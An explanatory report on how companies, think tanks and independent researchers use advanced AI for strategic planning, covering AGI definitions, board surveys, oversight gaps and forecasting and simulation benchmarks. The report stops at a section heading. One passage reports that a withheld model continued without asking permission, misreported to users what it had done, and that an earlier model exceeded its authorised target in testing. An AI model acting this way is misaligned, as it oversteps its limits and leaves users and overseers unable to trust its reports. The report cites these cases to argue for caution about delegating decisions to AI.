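# Strategic planning with advanced AI in companies, think tanks and independent research: the oversight gap and how to close it

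## What does it mean to plan with AGI outside government and universities?

Strategic planning means setting an organisation's long-term aims and choosing how to pursue them under uncertainty. Companies, think tanks (organisations that study public policy and often campaign on it) and independent researchers can now give parts of this work to artificial intelligence (AI). Since September 2026 some technology executives have claimed that the newest systems amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. When planners outside government and universities use such systems, they often don't have to disclose the work, keep records of it or submit it for review, whereas public bodies and universities often do.

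### Where AI enters a plan

Suppose a manufacturer's board must decide by spring whether to close a plant that has lost money for two years. The firm can use AI at six stages. AI can scan trade news, suppliers' accounts and the firm's own order book for signs that, for example, two large customers are redesigning the part the plant makes. It can forecast the chance that orders will fall below break-even within three years. It can build scenarios, which are consistent stories about the future (a new tariff, a jump in energy prices, a rival's collapse), so that the directors can test their choices against them. It can suggest options nobody on the board had raised, such as selling the site to its managers or retooling it. It can recommend one option and draft the board paper. Finally, it can act, by cancelling supply contracts or moving orders to another site.

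These steps differ in difficulty. *Generative AI for Strategic Plan Development* (Ponnock, 2025), whose content dates largely from 2023, divides a strategic plan into a vision of the future, goals, measurements, strategies and activities, and matches each part with the kind of thinking it needs. Summarising interviews and reports into themes for the vision is one of the easier tasks. Recommending is much harder, because it takes a grasp of the situation, a weighing of trade-offs and some sense of a very large range of possible answers. Ponnock tested software only on the summarising task, using techniques that current systems have long overtaken, so the results are out of date, but the ranking of tasks has aged better. An employee of the manufacturer can check a summary against the documents, but can't check a recommendation to close the plant in the same way, because the evidence arrives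 years later and the firm never sees what would have happened had it kept the plant open.

Mistakes in the early steps should be easier to catch, but in practice people are more likely to miss them. If the scan overlooks the customers' redesign, no scenario will include it, and the directors won't consider the important future, however carefully they deliberate.

In AI-assisted planning, AI supplies forecasts, scenarios, options or recommendations and a person decides. In delegated planning, an AI system makes or carries out some of the choices itself. This distinction can be hard to apply in a company. If a board discusses an AI-drafted closure plan for ten minutes and adopts it, the board has still formally made the decision. Delegation can also happen through a series of small choices. If scheduling software moves a few orders away from a weaker plant each week because unit costs are lower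 elsewhere, the plant may no longer be viable by the time the directors vote on closing it, even though they never delegated that decision.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American think tank RAND, advises policymakers on how to prepare for AGI and describes in unusual detail how AI was used to produce it. Between October and December 2025, the lead researcher supplied outlines and direction, and three large language models (systems trained on text to produce text) wrote most of the prose. Human reviewers then found wrong publication years, misattributed quotations, citations of papers that did not exist, outdated facts and claims stated more confidently than in their sources. In a last pass, each co-author checked every reference. The team saw no sign that the errors pushed the analysis in one direction,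 though it watched for blind spots that the models might share.

Sarma and colleagues say that human judgment guided every substantive decision in their report, and theirs is the only account available. On that account, the report is a case of assistance, even though machines did most of the writing. Sarma and colleagues also expect groups of AI agents to take over much of the cycle of drafting, criticism and revision that people ran by hand in 2025. Once those agents decide which objection to accept and which source to drop, some of the judgment will have passed from people to them.

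### Whether current systems count as AGI

OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) identifies two requirements in that definition, valuable work and autonomy. Sarma and colleagues keep the first and largely drop the second. They count a system as AGI if it can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains, whether or not it pursues goals by itself. Writing the manufacturer a first-rate closure analysis on request might help a system meet this RAND definition, but to meet the charter's it would also have to run the exercise with little supervision.

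Other definitions are based on learning. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how AI copes with unfamiliar problems, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under this definition, the main question is whether a system could learn an unfamiliar industry as fast as a capable new recruit. OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft used a financial definition. According to documents that Notes from the Circus cites from press reports, it treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. That definition would not help a director judge a forecast, though it may settle a contract.

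How planners define AGI can change their plans. Sarma and colleagues cite 2024 wargames in which participants' policy recommendations varied greatly depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they believed they had.

The argument over whether current systems are AGI intensified on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. No test of AGI is generally accepted, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold.

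Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are impressive. In this test, a model plays small interactive games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own features for preserving its reasoning between steps. With those features, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize nonetheless declined to call Astra AGI, because the games, unlike the world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. When a company plans to close a plant, for example, competitors change the rules halfway through, and the people making the decision may not agree on the goal.

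Results are more mixed on tests closer to office work. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked lower than OpenAI's previous model on an independent test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, and did worse at reasoning across long documents. The ranking is weak evidence about AGI because it compares models with each other, not with people. OpenAI also reports a score of 41.4% on a test of multistep business workflows, which is more relevant to planning, but without a human score for comparison it doesn't settle whether Astra is AGI either.

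Researchers disagree about whether AGI has arrived, and more test scores would not settle the question. Musser spoke to several of them for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI came with the first large language models, which could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, replies in effect that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, uses Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do himself. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, made a complaint like Bach's when Elon Musk announced the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human level. He asked why machines with vast training data still cannot match a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks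 Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). The ability to learn from limited experience matters to a company's board because decisions such as closing a plant are rare and leave few examples to learn from.

Infobae draws a distinction that suits planning well, between AI that does well-specified work while a person watches and AI that an employer could trust to work unsupervised. People who say that human-level AI is here mostly mean the first kind, and people who deny it tend to mean the second kind or superintelligence. The distinction is close to the one between assisted and delegated planning, and the evidence is weaker for delegated planning. When OpenAI launched Astra, it told users that they could delegate tasks with greater confidence in the model's judgment. It reported that Astra never went beyond its authorised target in an OpenAI test, while the previous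 model, without its production safeguards, had done so 48% of the time. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Infobae reports that in testing this model sometimes continued without asking permission and did not always tell the user accurately what it had done. A manufacturer could sensibly take advice from such a system and still refuse to let it cancel contracts.

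### Which questions depend on greater capability

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the legal definition is unchanged and covers a machine-based system that can, for objectives that people set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. The manufacturer's demand forecast meets that definition whether it comes from Astra or from a much simpler program.

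Most of the governance questions also apply whether or not a system is called AGI. They include whether anyone checked the sources behind a forecast, who made the decision and whether that person could have decided otherwise, and whether any surviving document would let an outsider find out. The invented papers in RAND's drafts show why sources need checking. These questions arise from observed use of ordinary, fallible systems. So does the question of how far an AI agent may act on a plan without asking, although the evidence there comes largely from developers' tests. Correlated error, in which many organisations make the same mistake because they rely on the same or similar models, doesn't require AGI either. If a dozen manufacturers ask one model about the same falling market, they may all close plants that the market could have supported. This example is inferred from how the systems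 work, and no one has documented such a case in this setting.

Other questions arise only if systems become more capable. If a system planned better than any director, a board might have no practical way to check its advice, and a director who overruled it might have to justify doing so. Human approval would then protect the people affected much less than it does today. A company with sole use of such a system might also gain a lead that rivals and regulators could not see. Sarma and colleagues think a new capability will probably exist inside the company that developed it before it is widely deployed. The rest of this argument is conjecture about systems whose existence is disputed.

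Postponing these questions until someone certifies AGI would still be a mistake. Sarma and colleagues observe that dangerous capabilities may come before AGI, however it is defined, and they want planners to tie reassessment to observable events, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks unaided. A board could likewise decide in advance what a system must demonstrate before it may act without approval.

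### Whom private planners answer to

Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Five oversight functions put that duty into practice:

- Prior review means that someone other than the planner examines a plan before it takes effect.
- Disclosure means that the planner tells outsiders that it used AI, and for what.
- Access to records means that an outsider can inspect the documents behind a plan, including any planning record (a retained account of what AI contributed, who checked it and who decided).
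- Challenge means that people whom the plan affects can contest it and get an answer.
- Sanction means that someone can impose a cost for a bad decision or a concealed one.

An organisation can do one of these without doing the others. The manufacturer might mention AI in its annual report but not show anyone the forecast. Its workers might contest the closure without knowing that a model had recommended it.

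In a company, the board can question the managers who commissioned a forecast, and shareholders can usually replace the board. Both have good reason to care whether the forecast was right, but less reason to care about harm to workers or the local community. Those groups have no role in this oversight unless a law or contract gives them one.

Think tanks answer to funders and trustees. RAND, for instance, discloses that operating income, gifts and grants funded the Sarma report, and states that clients and donors have no influence over its findings. It also put the manuscript through its own quality review. Many organisations do less. But a funder who likes a think tank's conclusions has little incentive to ask how much of the reasoning came from a model, and the people who would live under the recommended policy are not represented among the trustees.

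Independent researchers often answer only to their readers, but they can still have a lot of influence. Much of the literature on when AGI will arrive appears on blogs, forums and forecasting sites or in self-published analyses. Sarma and colleagues describe this literature as highly influential and say that some of its models shape expectations in industry and government. Readers can criticise such work, sometimes very well, or stop reading it, but they cannot make the author disclose the prompts given to an AI.

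Many planners don't fit neatly into any of these descriptions, and for them it is more useful to ask who can demand reasons for a particular plan. A state-owned company has directors like any other firm, but government ownership may also give it public duties. According to Ponnock, large consultancies dominate strategy work, with small teams that work for months and sometimes charge millions. They sell to ministries as well as manufacturers. When a consultancy uses AI to draft a ministry's plan, the ministry may owe the public an explanation, but the consultancy has the prompts and discarded drafts. A think tank inside a university may follow the university's research rules for a funded study, but no particular rules for a strategy memo that one of its fellows writes for a company.

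## How widely do these organisations already plan with AI?

Most company directors and think tanks now use AI for some of their work, but far fewer seem to use it to shape strategy. Directors mainly use it to summarise documents and explain unfamiliar subjects. In late 2025, only about one American director in ten used it for scenario planning. Many surveys don't distinguish between these uses. Suppose one director of the loss-making manufacturer asks a chatbot to summarise the paper on closing the plant, and another asks it for alternatives to closure. Most surveys would count both as users, although only the second has used AI to develop strategy.

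### Company boards

Nearly all the figures on boards come from firms with something to sell them. Diligent's *Boards Double Down on Scenario Planning, but 90% Lack AI Tools* and OnBoard (2026) both present surveys by makers of software for board meetings. Pantelides (2026), in *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices*, also presents such a survey, writing for a third maker, Board Intelligence. Morrison (2026), in *AI*, describes a follow-up by Diligent. Confluent, which published *Quick Thinking 2.0*, sells software that moves live data between business systems. Deloitte has a less direct interest in the results of *Board use of AI* (2026), because it is an accounting and consulting firm and ran the survey with the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional association.

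| Survey | Who answered, and when | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent | 200 directors of US public companies, September–October 2025 | Directors using AI tools for scenario planning | 10% |
| Diligent follow-up, in Morrison | 104 directors of US public companies, mid-2026 | Directors who had used generative AI for board work in the past six months | 82% |
| OnBoard | 531 directors, executives and board staff, closed 1 June 2026 | Directors who had used AI for board work in the past six months | 92% |
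| Deloitte | 92 public and 14 private companies, mostly through their corporate secretaries and lawyers, March–April 2026 | Public companies whose boards had, to the respondent's knowledge, used AI for scenario analysis in the past six months | 8% |
| Board Intelligence, in Pantelides | 405 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs in the UK, US, Nordics and Middle East, published June 2026 | Respondents whose boards had discussed which decisions should be human-led and which AI-led | 84% |
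| Confluent | 200 UK chief executives, founders and other senior leaders, 2026 | Leaders who "use AI to make their decisions" | 62% |

All the surveys of boards ended before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. They describe the use of ordinary chatbots and specialist software, and none measures planning with a system that its makers call AGI.

Directors mostly use AI to prepare for meetings. Of the directors in OnBoard's survey who used AI, 54% had it summarise board papers and other documents, 40% used it for research or data analysis, and 33% used it to anticipate questions and prepare responses. Morrison lists similar uses, along with comparing the company with its peers. OnBoard's sample also includes nonprofit organisations, whose directors most often used AI for meeting minutes, so its 92% figure is a poor guide to how companies use AI in strategy. Only 14% of its respondents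 said AI had improved scenario planning on their board. But a summary can still affect a plan by leaving something out, as a faulty scan can.

Use has probably grown quickly. Morrison compares the 82% figure from mid-2026 with 66% in September 2025. But in Diligent's own release, the 66% was the share of boards using AI in the boardroom, while the later figure counts individual directors, so part of the rise may come from that difference.

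Strategic use looks much rarer in both surveys that asked about it directly. In Diligent's survey, 84% of directors had significantly changed how they did scenario planning, usually by widening the scenarios or spending more time on them, but only 10% used AI tools for it. Only 3% of boards had fully integrated AI into risk oversight and strategic decisions. Deloitte asked public companies whether their boards had used AI for particular kinds of oversight and got 61 replies. Of these, 8% (about five companies) reported using it for scenario analysis and 7% (about four) for reviewing or developing strategy. All four in the strategy group appear to have been worth more than $10 billion. One or two different answers would change these percentages noticeably.

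Corporate secretaries organise a board's meetings and usually keep its minutes, but 72% of those who replied answered "unsure" when asked whether directors were using AI. In the other surveys from that time, more than four in five directors said that they were. Some of the gap may be because AI enthusiasts are more willing to answer a software company's questions about AI. But both results could also be right, because a secretary won't know that a director has pasted a board paper into a personal chatbot account unless the director mentions it. The secretary then can't include the chatbot's contribution in a planning record. Only about 6% of the public companies in Deloitte's survey monitored or audited company devices and accounts for unapproved AI use.

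Many directors also use the same products. In OnBoard's survey, 58% of respondents used ChatGPT for board work and 53% used Microsoft Copilot. This overlap could lead boards to make the same mistakes, but it isn't evidence that they have.

### Internal policies

The surveys roughly agree on how many boards lack written rules for AI, despite their different sponsors and respondents. Morrison reports that 54% of directors said their companies had no policy on directors' use of AI. In Deloitte's survey, 51% of public companies and 73% of private ones had no policy, guidance or governance practice specific to the board, though only 11 private companies answered. In OnBoard's survey, 63% of boards had no formal policy, including 25% that were drafting one, and only 6% had a policy enforced through signatures and regular reviews.

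Existing policies mainly protect confidential information. Among the public companies Deloitte surveyed, 28% had guidance on security, confidentiality or legal privilege, 26% had rules on acceptable use, and 21% had guidance on legal matters, disclosure or record-keeping. Only 8% set expectations for human review or for checking sources or accuracy. At many companies, a director could therefore follow the policy and leave no record of what AI contributed to a plan.

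OnBoard argues that boards with a written policy also tend to be better boards. On boards with an enforced policy, 88% of respondents rated effectiveness favourably, compared with 55% on boards with no policy. These are self-ratings, and OnBoard sells a product that it presents as the secure alternative to consumer chatbots. It acknowledges that boards with enforced policies tend to be larger or better resourced, so the comparison can't show that the policy caused the difference.

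### Claims that AI makes the decisions

In Board Intelligence's survey, 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should continue to make as AI improves (Birchall, 2026, *Bots in the boardroom*). Another 34% had discussed the question without formally proposing changes, and 15% had discussed AI but left any action to management (Chandler, 2026, *AI in the Boardroom*). The 49% figure is often repeated, but accounts of what it measures differ. *AI in the Boardroom* describes this group as having reached the "implementation stage", then explains that they are discussing what to delegate. Board Stewardship's *Four In Five U.K. Boards Assess AI's Role In Corporate Decision-Making* misreports the figure as the share of British boards implementing AI in their decisions, although the survey covered four regions.

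Birchall describes a conversation about limits, so the 49% would include a board that reviewed the question and kept every decision for its human members. Pantelides, a senior director at Board Intelligence, told Chandler that boards are mostly unwilling to delegate decisions on mergers, strategy or crises, and that they shouldn't delegate them.

The claim attached to Confluent's 62% figure has changed in a similar way. The company's own page says 62% of leaders "use AI to make their decisions". The press text in Finance Derivative's *UK bosses can’t make decisions without AI* says 62% use it for the majority of their decisions. Associations Now's *Can AI Make Executive Decisions?* repeats the stronger version and adds that 46% of bosses rely more on AI than on colleagues' advice.

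The wording of the survey questions could account for much of the gap between the 62% of leaders who decide with AI and the 10% of directors who use it for scenario planning. An executive who looks up a competitor's prices with a chatbot before setting a discount has arguably used AI to make a decision, and executives make many such decisions in a week. Scenario planning is a specific task that a board might do a few times a year. The respondents also differ, since Confluent surveyed British executives and Diligent surveyed American directors, many of whom are part-time. Using AI doesn't seem to mean handing over the decision, because 59% of Confluent's leaders still frequently relied on gut instinct.

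Sponsorship probably affected which questions the firms asked and which answers they put in the headline. Confluent benefits if executives believe that their rivals already make decisions at machine speed. It also reports that 85% of its respondents wanted to hire a dedicated "Data Streaming Engineer", a specialist in the kind of product it sells. That share is surprisingly high for business leaders in general, which raises doubts about how Confluent chose its respondents or worded its questions. Diligent benefits from a low figure, because it sells AI tools to boards and can present the other 90% as unprepared. Its 10% is still the better evidence because it concerns a specific planning task, while we can learn very little about strategic planning from the 62%.

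Surveys of directors may also miss AI that enters a plan before the board sees it. Based on some respondents' comments, Deloitte suggests that reported use sometimes meant managers or governance staff using AI to prepare board materials. The manufacturer's finance department could use AI to forecast demand and draft the closure paper, and directors who had never used a chatbot would then vote on it. In Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*, six in ten directors say generative AI is already producing at least moderate measurable change inside their companies. That figure covers the whole business, and it is unknown how much of the change reaches strategy departments.

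### Lloyds and other named cases

In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies listed in London, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board, according to Birchall. Board Intelligence supplied the agent. Quinn reports in *Lloyds Trials AI “Boardroom Bot” in FTSE First* that it has access to confidential material under strict controls. So far it has mainly helped executives prepare for meetings by analysing and summarising documents. Nicola Putland, the bank's corporate governance director, cautiously told Retail Banker International that Lloyds was "trialling" AI tools to get faster analysis and a broader range of perspectives.

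Pippa Begg, who runs the supplier, Board Intelligence, imagines the agent later being able to interrupt a meeting to disagree with directors, though she calls giving it a formal vote a "dangerous leap". Retail Banker International lists checking decisions for bias among Lloyds's present uses of the agent, while Chandler treats it as a possible future use. An agent that tells directors they are biased in favour of a merger comes much closer to shaping their choice than one that summarises the merger papers. None of these accounts identifies a decision that the agent changed.

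Lloyds' peers may be using AI mainly for clerical work, but the evidence is thin. The GC100, an association of general counsel and company secretaries at FTSE 100 companies, polled its members and received 109 responses. According to Nail's *AI takes first tentative steps into FTSE 100 UK Boardrooms*, the poll covered board packs and minute-taking, which are among the lower-risk uses. No software vendor was behind the poll, but it did not cover strategy.

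The clearer examples of AI shaping a strategic choice are second-hand. Diligent's chief executive, who sells such tools, told Birchall about a director at an acquisitive company who asks AI to argue against every deal, and about a chief executive who has it play an activist investor. He didn't name the companies. In both cases AI adds arguments, but people still make the decision. A few investors have gone further. Pantelides told Chandler that Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund in Abu Dhabi, has an AI member on its investment committee, and Kazakhstan's Samruk-Kazyna gave an AI board member a vote. The head of the board practice at the search firm Odgers told Birchall that he knew of boards that had given AI a seat and a vote, but said this remained "very uncommon".

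### Foresight teams

Strategic foresight is the practice of exploring several plausible futures so that an organisation can prepare for them. Foresight professionals are closer to planning than most directors are, and they use AI more for planning tasks. The World Economic Forum and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) questioned 167 of them, from 55 countries, in mid-2025. Two-thirds used AI in some part of their foresight work, according to the World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future*.

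The Forum sorts that use into levels. At the first, AI gathers and summarises material, scans for signs of change and groups what it finds. Between 60% and 69% of participants used it for such tasks, nearly everyone who used AI at all. Fewer have reached the second level, where practitioners have AI suggest scenarios or test ideas that people have written. A handful of teams have built AI into the whole process, in some cases with agents that continuously collect and analyse information. Only these teams come near delegated planning, and even there the agents mostly handle information and leave the choice of strategy to people.

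The benefits practitioners named fit the same pattern. Saving time was the most common, at 39%, while 12% named ideas and creativity and 10% named developing scenarios. Many also worried about shallow or untrustworthy output. The survey averaged three respondents per country, too few for national comparisons, and it predates more than a year of rapid improvement in the models.

The published breakdown by sector covers how useful people found AI. Among civil society respondents with experience of it, 43% called it highly useful, and 47% of private-sector respondents called it moderately useful. These percentages refer to different answers, so they don't show which sector uses AI more. Public-sector teams were more cautious, and OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight* attributes limits on their adoption to data-security constraints and unclear guidelines. Some of that caution comes from information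 rules that private teams might not face, but unclear guidelines also played a part, so the public sector's lower use isn't simply a sign of better oversight.

### Think tanks and independent researchers

Think tanks use AI about as widely as company boards do. In the survey for On Think Tanks' *2026 State of the Sector Report* (2026), 84% of respondents worldwide reported using it, commonly for writing, note-taking, transcription and research support. On Think Tanks, which studies and supports the sector, presented this as an emerging finding at its 2026 conference and gave no sample size. One speaker there warned that weaker organisations may drop out of the survey over time, which would bias the results towards stronger ones. Participants also said that rules on ethics and disclosure lagged behind the use of AI.

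A study of UK think tanks suggests that AI can be widely used yet have little influence on the analysis itself. Researchers invited 554 policy analysts and researchers at 94 think tanks to complete a survey, and interviewed eight of them. In an article published in May 2026, they concluded that generative AI played a rather insignificant role in policy analysis. Analysts used it for menial tasks and for publishing and promoting their work, but still developed ideas and policies themselves, with only some help from AI. Some were concerned that their organisations lacked concrete policies on its use, and their biggest worry was that careless use would lower the quality of proposals.

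The two findings are compatible because a think tank can count as an adopter if its staff transcribe interviews with AI, even if they have never used it to work on a recommendation. The British finding needs some caution because the 554 are people invited, not people who replied, and eight interviews can't represent a whole sector. Its evidence may also be older than its publication date suggests, since a conference paper from September 2024 presented survey and interview data on UK think tanks and generative AI.

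On Think Tanks' *AI use in think tanks* (2024) describes a survey of 111 think-tank communications staff in 21 countries between February and April 2024. Of these staff, 90% used AI at work and 25% said they had used it without disclosing it. Among organisations, 28% were developing AI policies. Only 26% of staff said their organisation's research teams used AI, but communications staff may not know whether researchers use it.

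Some organisations now use AI for much more than menial tasks. Language models wrote most of the prose in RAND's report on AGI, and the Iraqi organisation iNNOV8 has launched DARA, a human-supervised AI researcher that has produced a paper. On Think Tanks' *DARA, trust and the next stage of AI in think tanks* (2026) describes the paper as AI-generated and notes that iNNOV8 presents DARA openly. Both organisations disclosed their use of AI, and a think tank that used it this way without saying so would be much harder to find.

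There is no comparable figure for independent researchers. None of these surveys reports them separately, and they would be hard to sample because no employer or professional register lists everyone who publishes forecasts on a blog or sells scenarios to clients. It is therefore unknown what share of them use AI, whether they use it only to draft text or also to produce probabilities, and how often they tell readers. One guess is that they use it more than think-tank analysts do, because they have no research assistants and no employer's policy to follow.

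## How good is AI's strategic advice, and how does it go wrong?

AI already does better than experienced managers on some forecasting tasks, and a few of the newest models can run a simulated company at a profit. There is much less evidence on whether a real board does better by following a model's advice, because researchers can rarely find out whether strategic advice was right.

### Why advice is hard to test

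A company has to wait years for results, can't compare them with those of the option it rejected, and has to allow for luck. If the manufacturer closes its plant and energy prices double the next month, for reasons that neither the model nor the board foresaw, a badly reasoned decision could look clever. A company closes too few plants for this kind of luck to average out, as it does when we judge a weather forecaster on hundreds of days.

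Researchers could test models on past decisions instead, but those decisions may be in the models' training data. Siddiqui and Perera (2026) met this problem in *RehearsalBench*, for which they collected 38 real changes at organisations such as call centres and software teams. In a recognition check, at least one model flagged 37 of the 38 cases. A model can recognise a case without having learned its outcome, so they disguised most of the cases more heavily and asked each model directly about the outcomes. They excluded 29 combinations of model and case in which the model seemed to recall the outcome. A director who tests a chatbot on a famous merger is unlikely to take such care, and may credit it with good judgement when it is recalling what happened.

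The scoring method matters too. Ponnock scored AI-generated themes by how closely they resembled a government office's published plan, so a program could have scored well by reproducing a bad plan. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), a test in which models move resources around seven invented companies, scores the results with fixed rules. It acknowledges that such rules may misjudge a sound plan whose reasons are poorly explained, or a bad allocation that is argued well. Directors reading a board paper could easily misjudge a well-argued bad allocation too.

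The better experiments either ask for forecasts of events that haven't happened yet or use a simulation in which researchers can try both options.

### Forecasting which ventures would raise money

Felipe Csaszar, Aticus Peterson and Daniel Wilde, who study strategy at three American universities, ran the strongest forecasting test. They chose 30 technology ventures that had launched on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter after the models' training data ended and were still raising money. The results didn't exist yet, so no model could have memorised them. Each model predicted which venture in each of the 435 possible pairs would raise more, and judged every pair in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. The researchers compared the models' predictions with those of 346 managers and three investors with MBA training.

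In *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, Smelser (2026) reports that the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked the winner in nearly four out of five comparisons, while the best human result was about three out of five. The model's ranking of all 30 ventures had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.04 to 0.45 for the human rankings.

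A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose a forecaster ranks five ventures by how much money they will raise:

| Venture | Actual rank | Predicted rank | Difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |

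The squared differences add up to 6. For *n* ventures without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6*S*/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *S* is that sum. With five ventures, this gives 1 − 36/120, or 0.7, which is close to Gemini's score. The forecaster put eight of the ten pairs in the right order but ranked B above A, the most successful venture, so an investor who could back only one would have picked B. The correlation counts a mistake about two mediocre ventures as heavily as a mistake about the two best, but a company choosing a strategy usually cares far more about the best ones.

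The researchers collected the predictions before anyone knew the outcomes, so memorization is unlikely to explain the result. The result also likely understates what the best models can do now, since Gemini 2.5 Pro is well behind them. The human comparison is weaker, because three investors can't represent the whole profession.

It is less clear how far the result applies to strategy as a whole. Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe that asking whether AI can do strategy forces us to define it. In the tournament, other people had already thought of the ventures, designed the products and written the pitches. The forecasters' choices didn't affect the outcomes, nobody reacted to them, and their accuracy could be judged within weeks by a single number. The manufacturer's board, by contrast, needs somebody to think of retooling the plant before anyone can rank that option against closure.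 If the firm announces a closure, customers may leave early, and the success of retooling will depend partly on how well the firm does it. Csaszar told Smelser that he wasn't claiming AI had reached the point in strategy that it reached in chess in 1997, when a computer beat the world champion.

In the same tournament, combining people's predictions with the best model's made them less accurate than the model's alone, which the researchers call an "augmentation trap". We should expect this when a strong forecaster is averaged with a weaker one. But NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?* makes clear that the predictions were combined statistically, without anyone reading the model's reasoning and objecting to it. The experiment therefore didn't test reviews that add information the model lacked, such as when a director notices that a demand forecast relies on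 a contract that lapsed last year. The finding gives companies a reason not to adjust a good forecast on a hunch, but it doesn't justify skipping checks of the forecast's assumptions.

### Running a simulated company

A simulation lets researchers see what each choice leads to, but they must decide in advance how the simulated world works. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes an early experiment, based on the car industry, in which AI beat human participants on profitability and market share but faltered when something unpredictable happened. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 models on a business-school exercise about a battery maker that must balance this year's profits against investment in new technology. Models tend to do well against people in exercises like this, where the payoffs are well defined.

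AI models have done worse in longer, messier simulations. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave 16 models an invented software company with $1 million in cash and no customers, and had them run it for 500 simulated days. The models set prices, bought advertising, funded research and negotiated with large customers. They had to work out how satisfied customers were and how much they would pay from cancellations, complaints and sales. Each model had three runs, and only three models finished any run with more than the $1 million they started with. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, ended with $12.6 million, while a simple program with fixed prices and a few spending rules ended with $15.8 million.

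The comparison with the simple program is a little unfair to the models, because Chen and colleagues reported the best of many versions of the program but gave each model three attempts. The differences between a model's own attempts are more worrying for a planner. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. A board usually asks for a strategy once, and it can't tell whether it is getting a good run or a bad one. The software around the model also mattered. When Chen and colleagues ran Fable 5 and Sol inside their developers' coding products, the models took fewer steps per simulated day and performed worse, so a company can't assume that a model's published score applies to the product it has bought.

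A newer simulation includes GPT-6 Astra and gives a better picture of current systems. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) had eight models run competing companies in one market, again for 500 days, and compared them with a fixed set of rules. Astra, Sol and Qwen 3.8 Max made money on average and beat the rules, which lost about $47,000. The other five models did worse than the rules. Astra gained about $117,000 on average and Sol about $98,000, and neither ever went bankrupt. However, 145 of the 216 company results were losses.

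Yan and colleagues also measured how each model affected its competitors by replacing it with the fixed rules and running the market again. With Sol in charge, a company earned on average about $132,000 more than it did under the rules, but its seven rivals together earned about $221,000 less. With Astra in charge, the company and its rivals both did better. These averages come from only three versions of the simulated economy, so the exact amounts mean little, but they show that a strategy can help the company that pays for the advice while hurting the market as a whole. In some runs, with no human manager to intervene, Doubao Seed 1.8 also followed DeepSeek V4 Pro's price cuts and sometimes discounted further. This is how a price war starts, though Yan and colleagues offer it only as a possible explanation for the two companies' results.

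Both simulations test delegated planning, because the models carried out their own decisions. RehearsalBench tests something closer to the advice a manager might ask for. Siddiqui and Perera built 14 invented banks from old call-centre records and asked ten models to propose changes to each bank's call centre. They then asked every model to predict the effects of the same list of changes, such as cutting two staff or installing an AI voice agent. The simulator replays the same calls under each plan, so the researchers could see the outcome of the option a real manager would have turned down.

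Nine models had enough complete runs to be ranked, and seven of them proposed plans worth 5–7% of the cost of changing nothing. Astra came first, at 6.8%, and in half its runs it beat the best plan found by a computer search of 540 alternatives. On average, every model also correctly predicted whether each change would raise or lower a result.

The models were much worse at predicting how large the effects would be. They predicted that the voice agent would raise the share of callers who rang back by 0.46 to 0.58 percentage points, but the simulated rise was 0.10 points. They predicted that a call-back service would shorten waits by 1.1 to 5.4 seconds, but the simulated reduction was 0.2 seconds. Managers often need to know the size of an effect to make a decision, because a service that saves callers only 0.2 seconds isn't worth buying.

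The simulator relies on old call records, from 1999 to 2003, and its designers had to assume the effects of modern AI tools from published ranges. Siddiqui's company, Afterflow, keeps the simulator and scoring code private, so outsiders can't check them. As a partial test, the researchers had 12 models forecast the effects of 33 real changes. The models ranked in nearly the same order as they had for forecasting in the simulation, with a rank correlation of 0.92. However, their scores on the real changes were close together, and part of the agreement may reflect skill at judging uncertainty. No one yet knows whether a real call centre would benefit from the models' plans.

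### Agreement, false confidence and invented evidence

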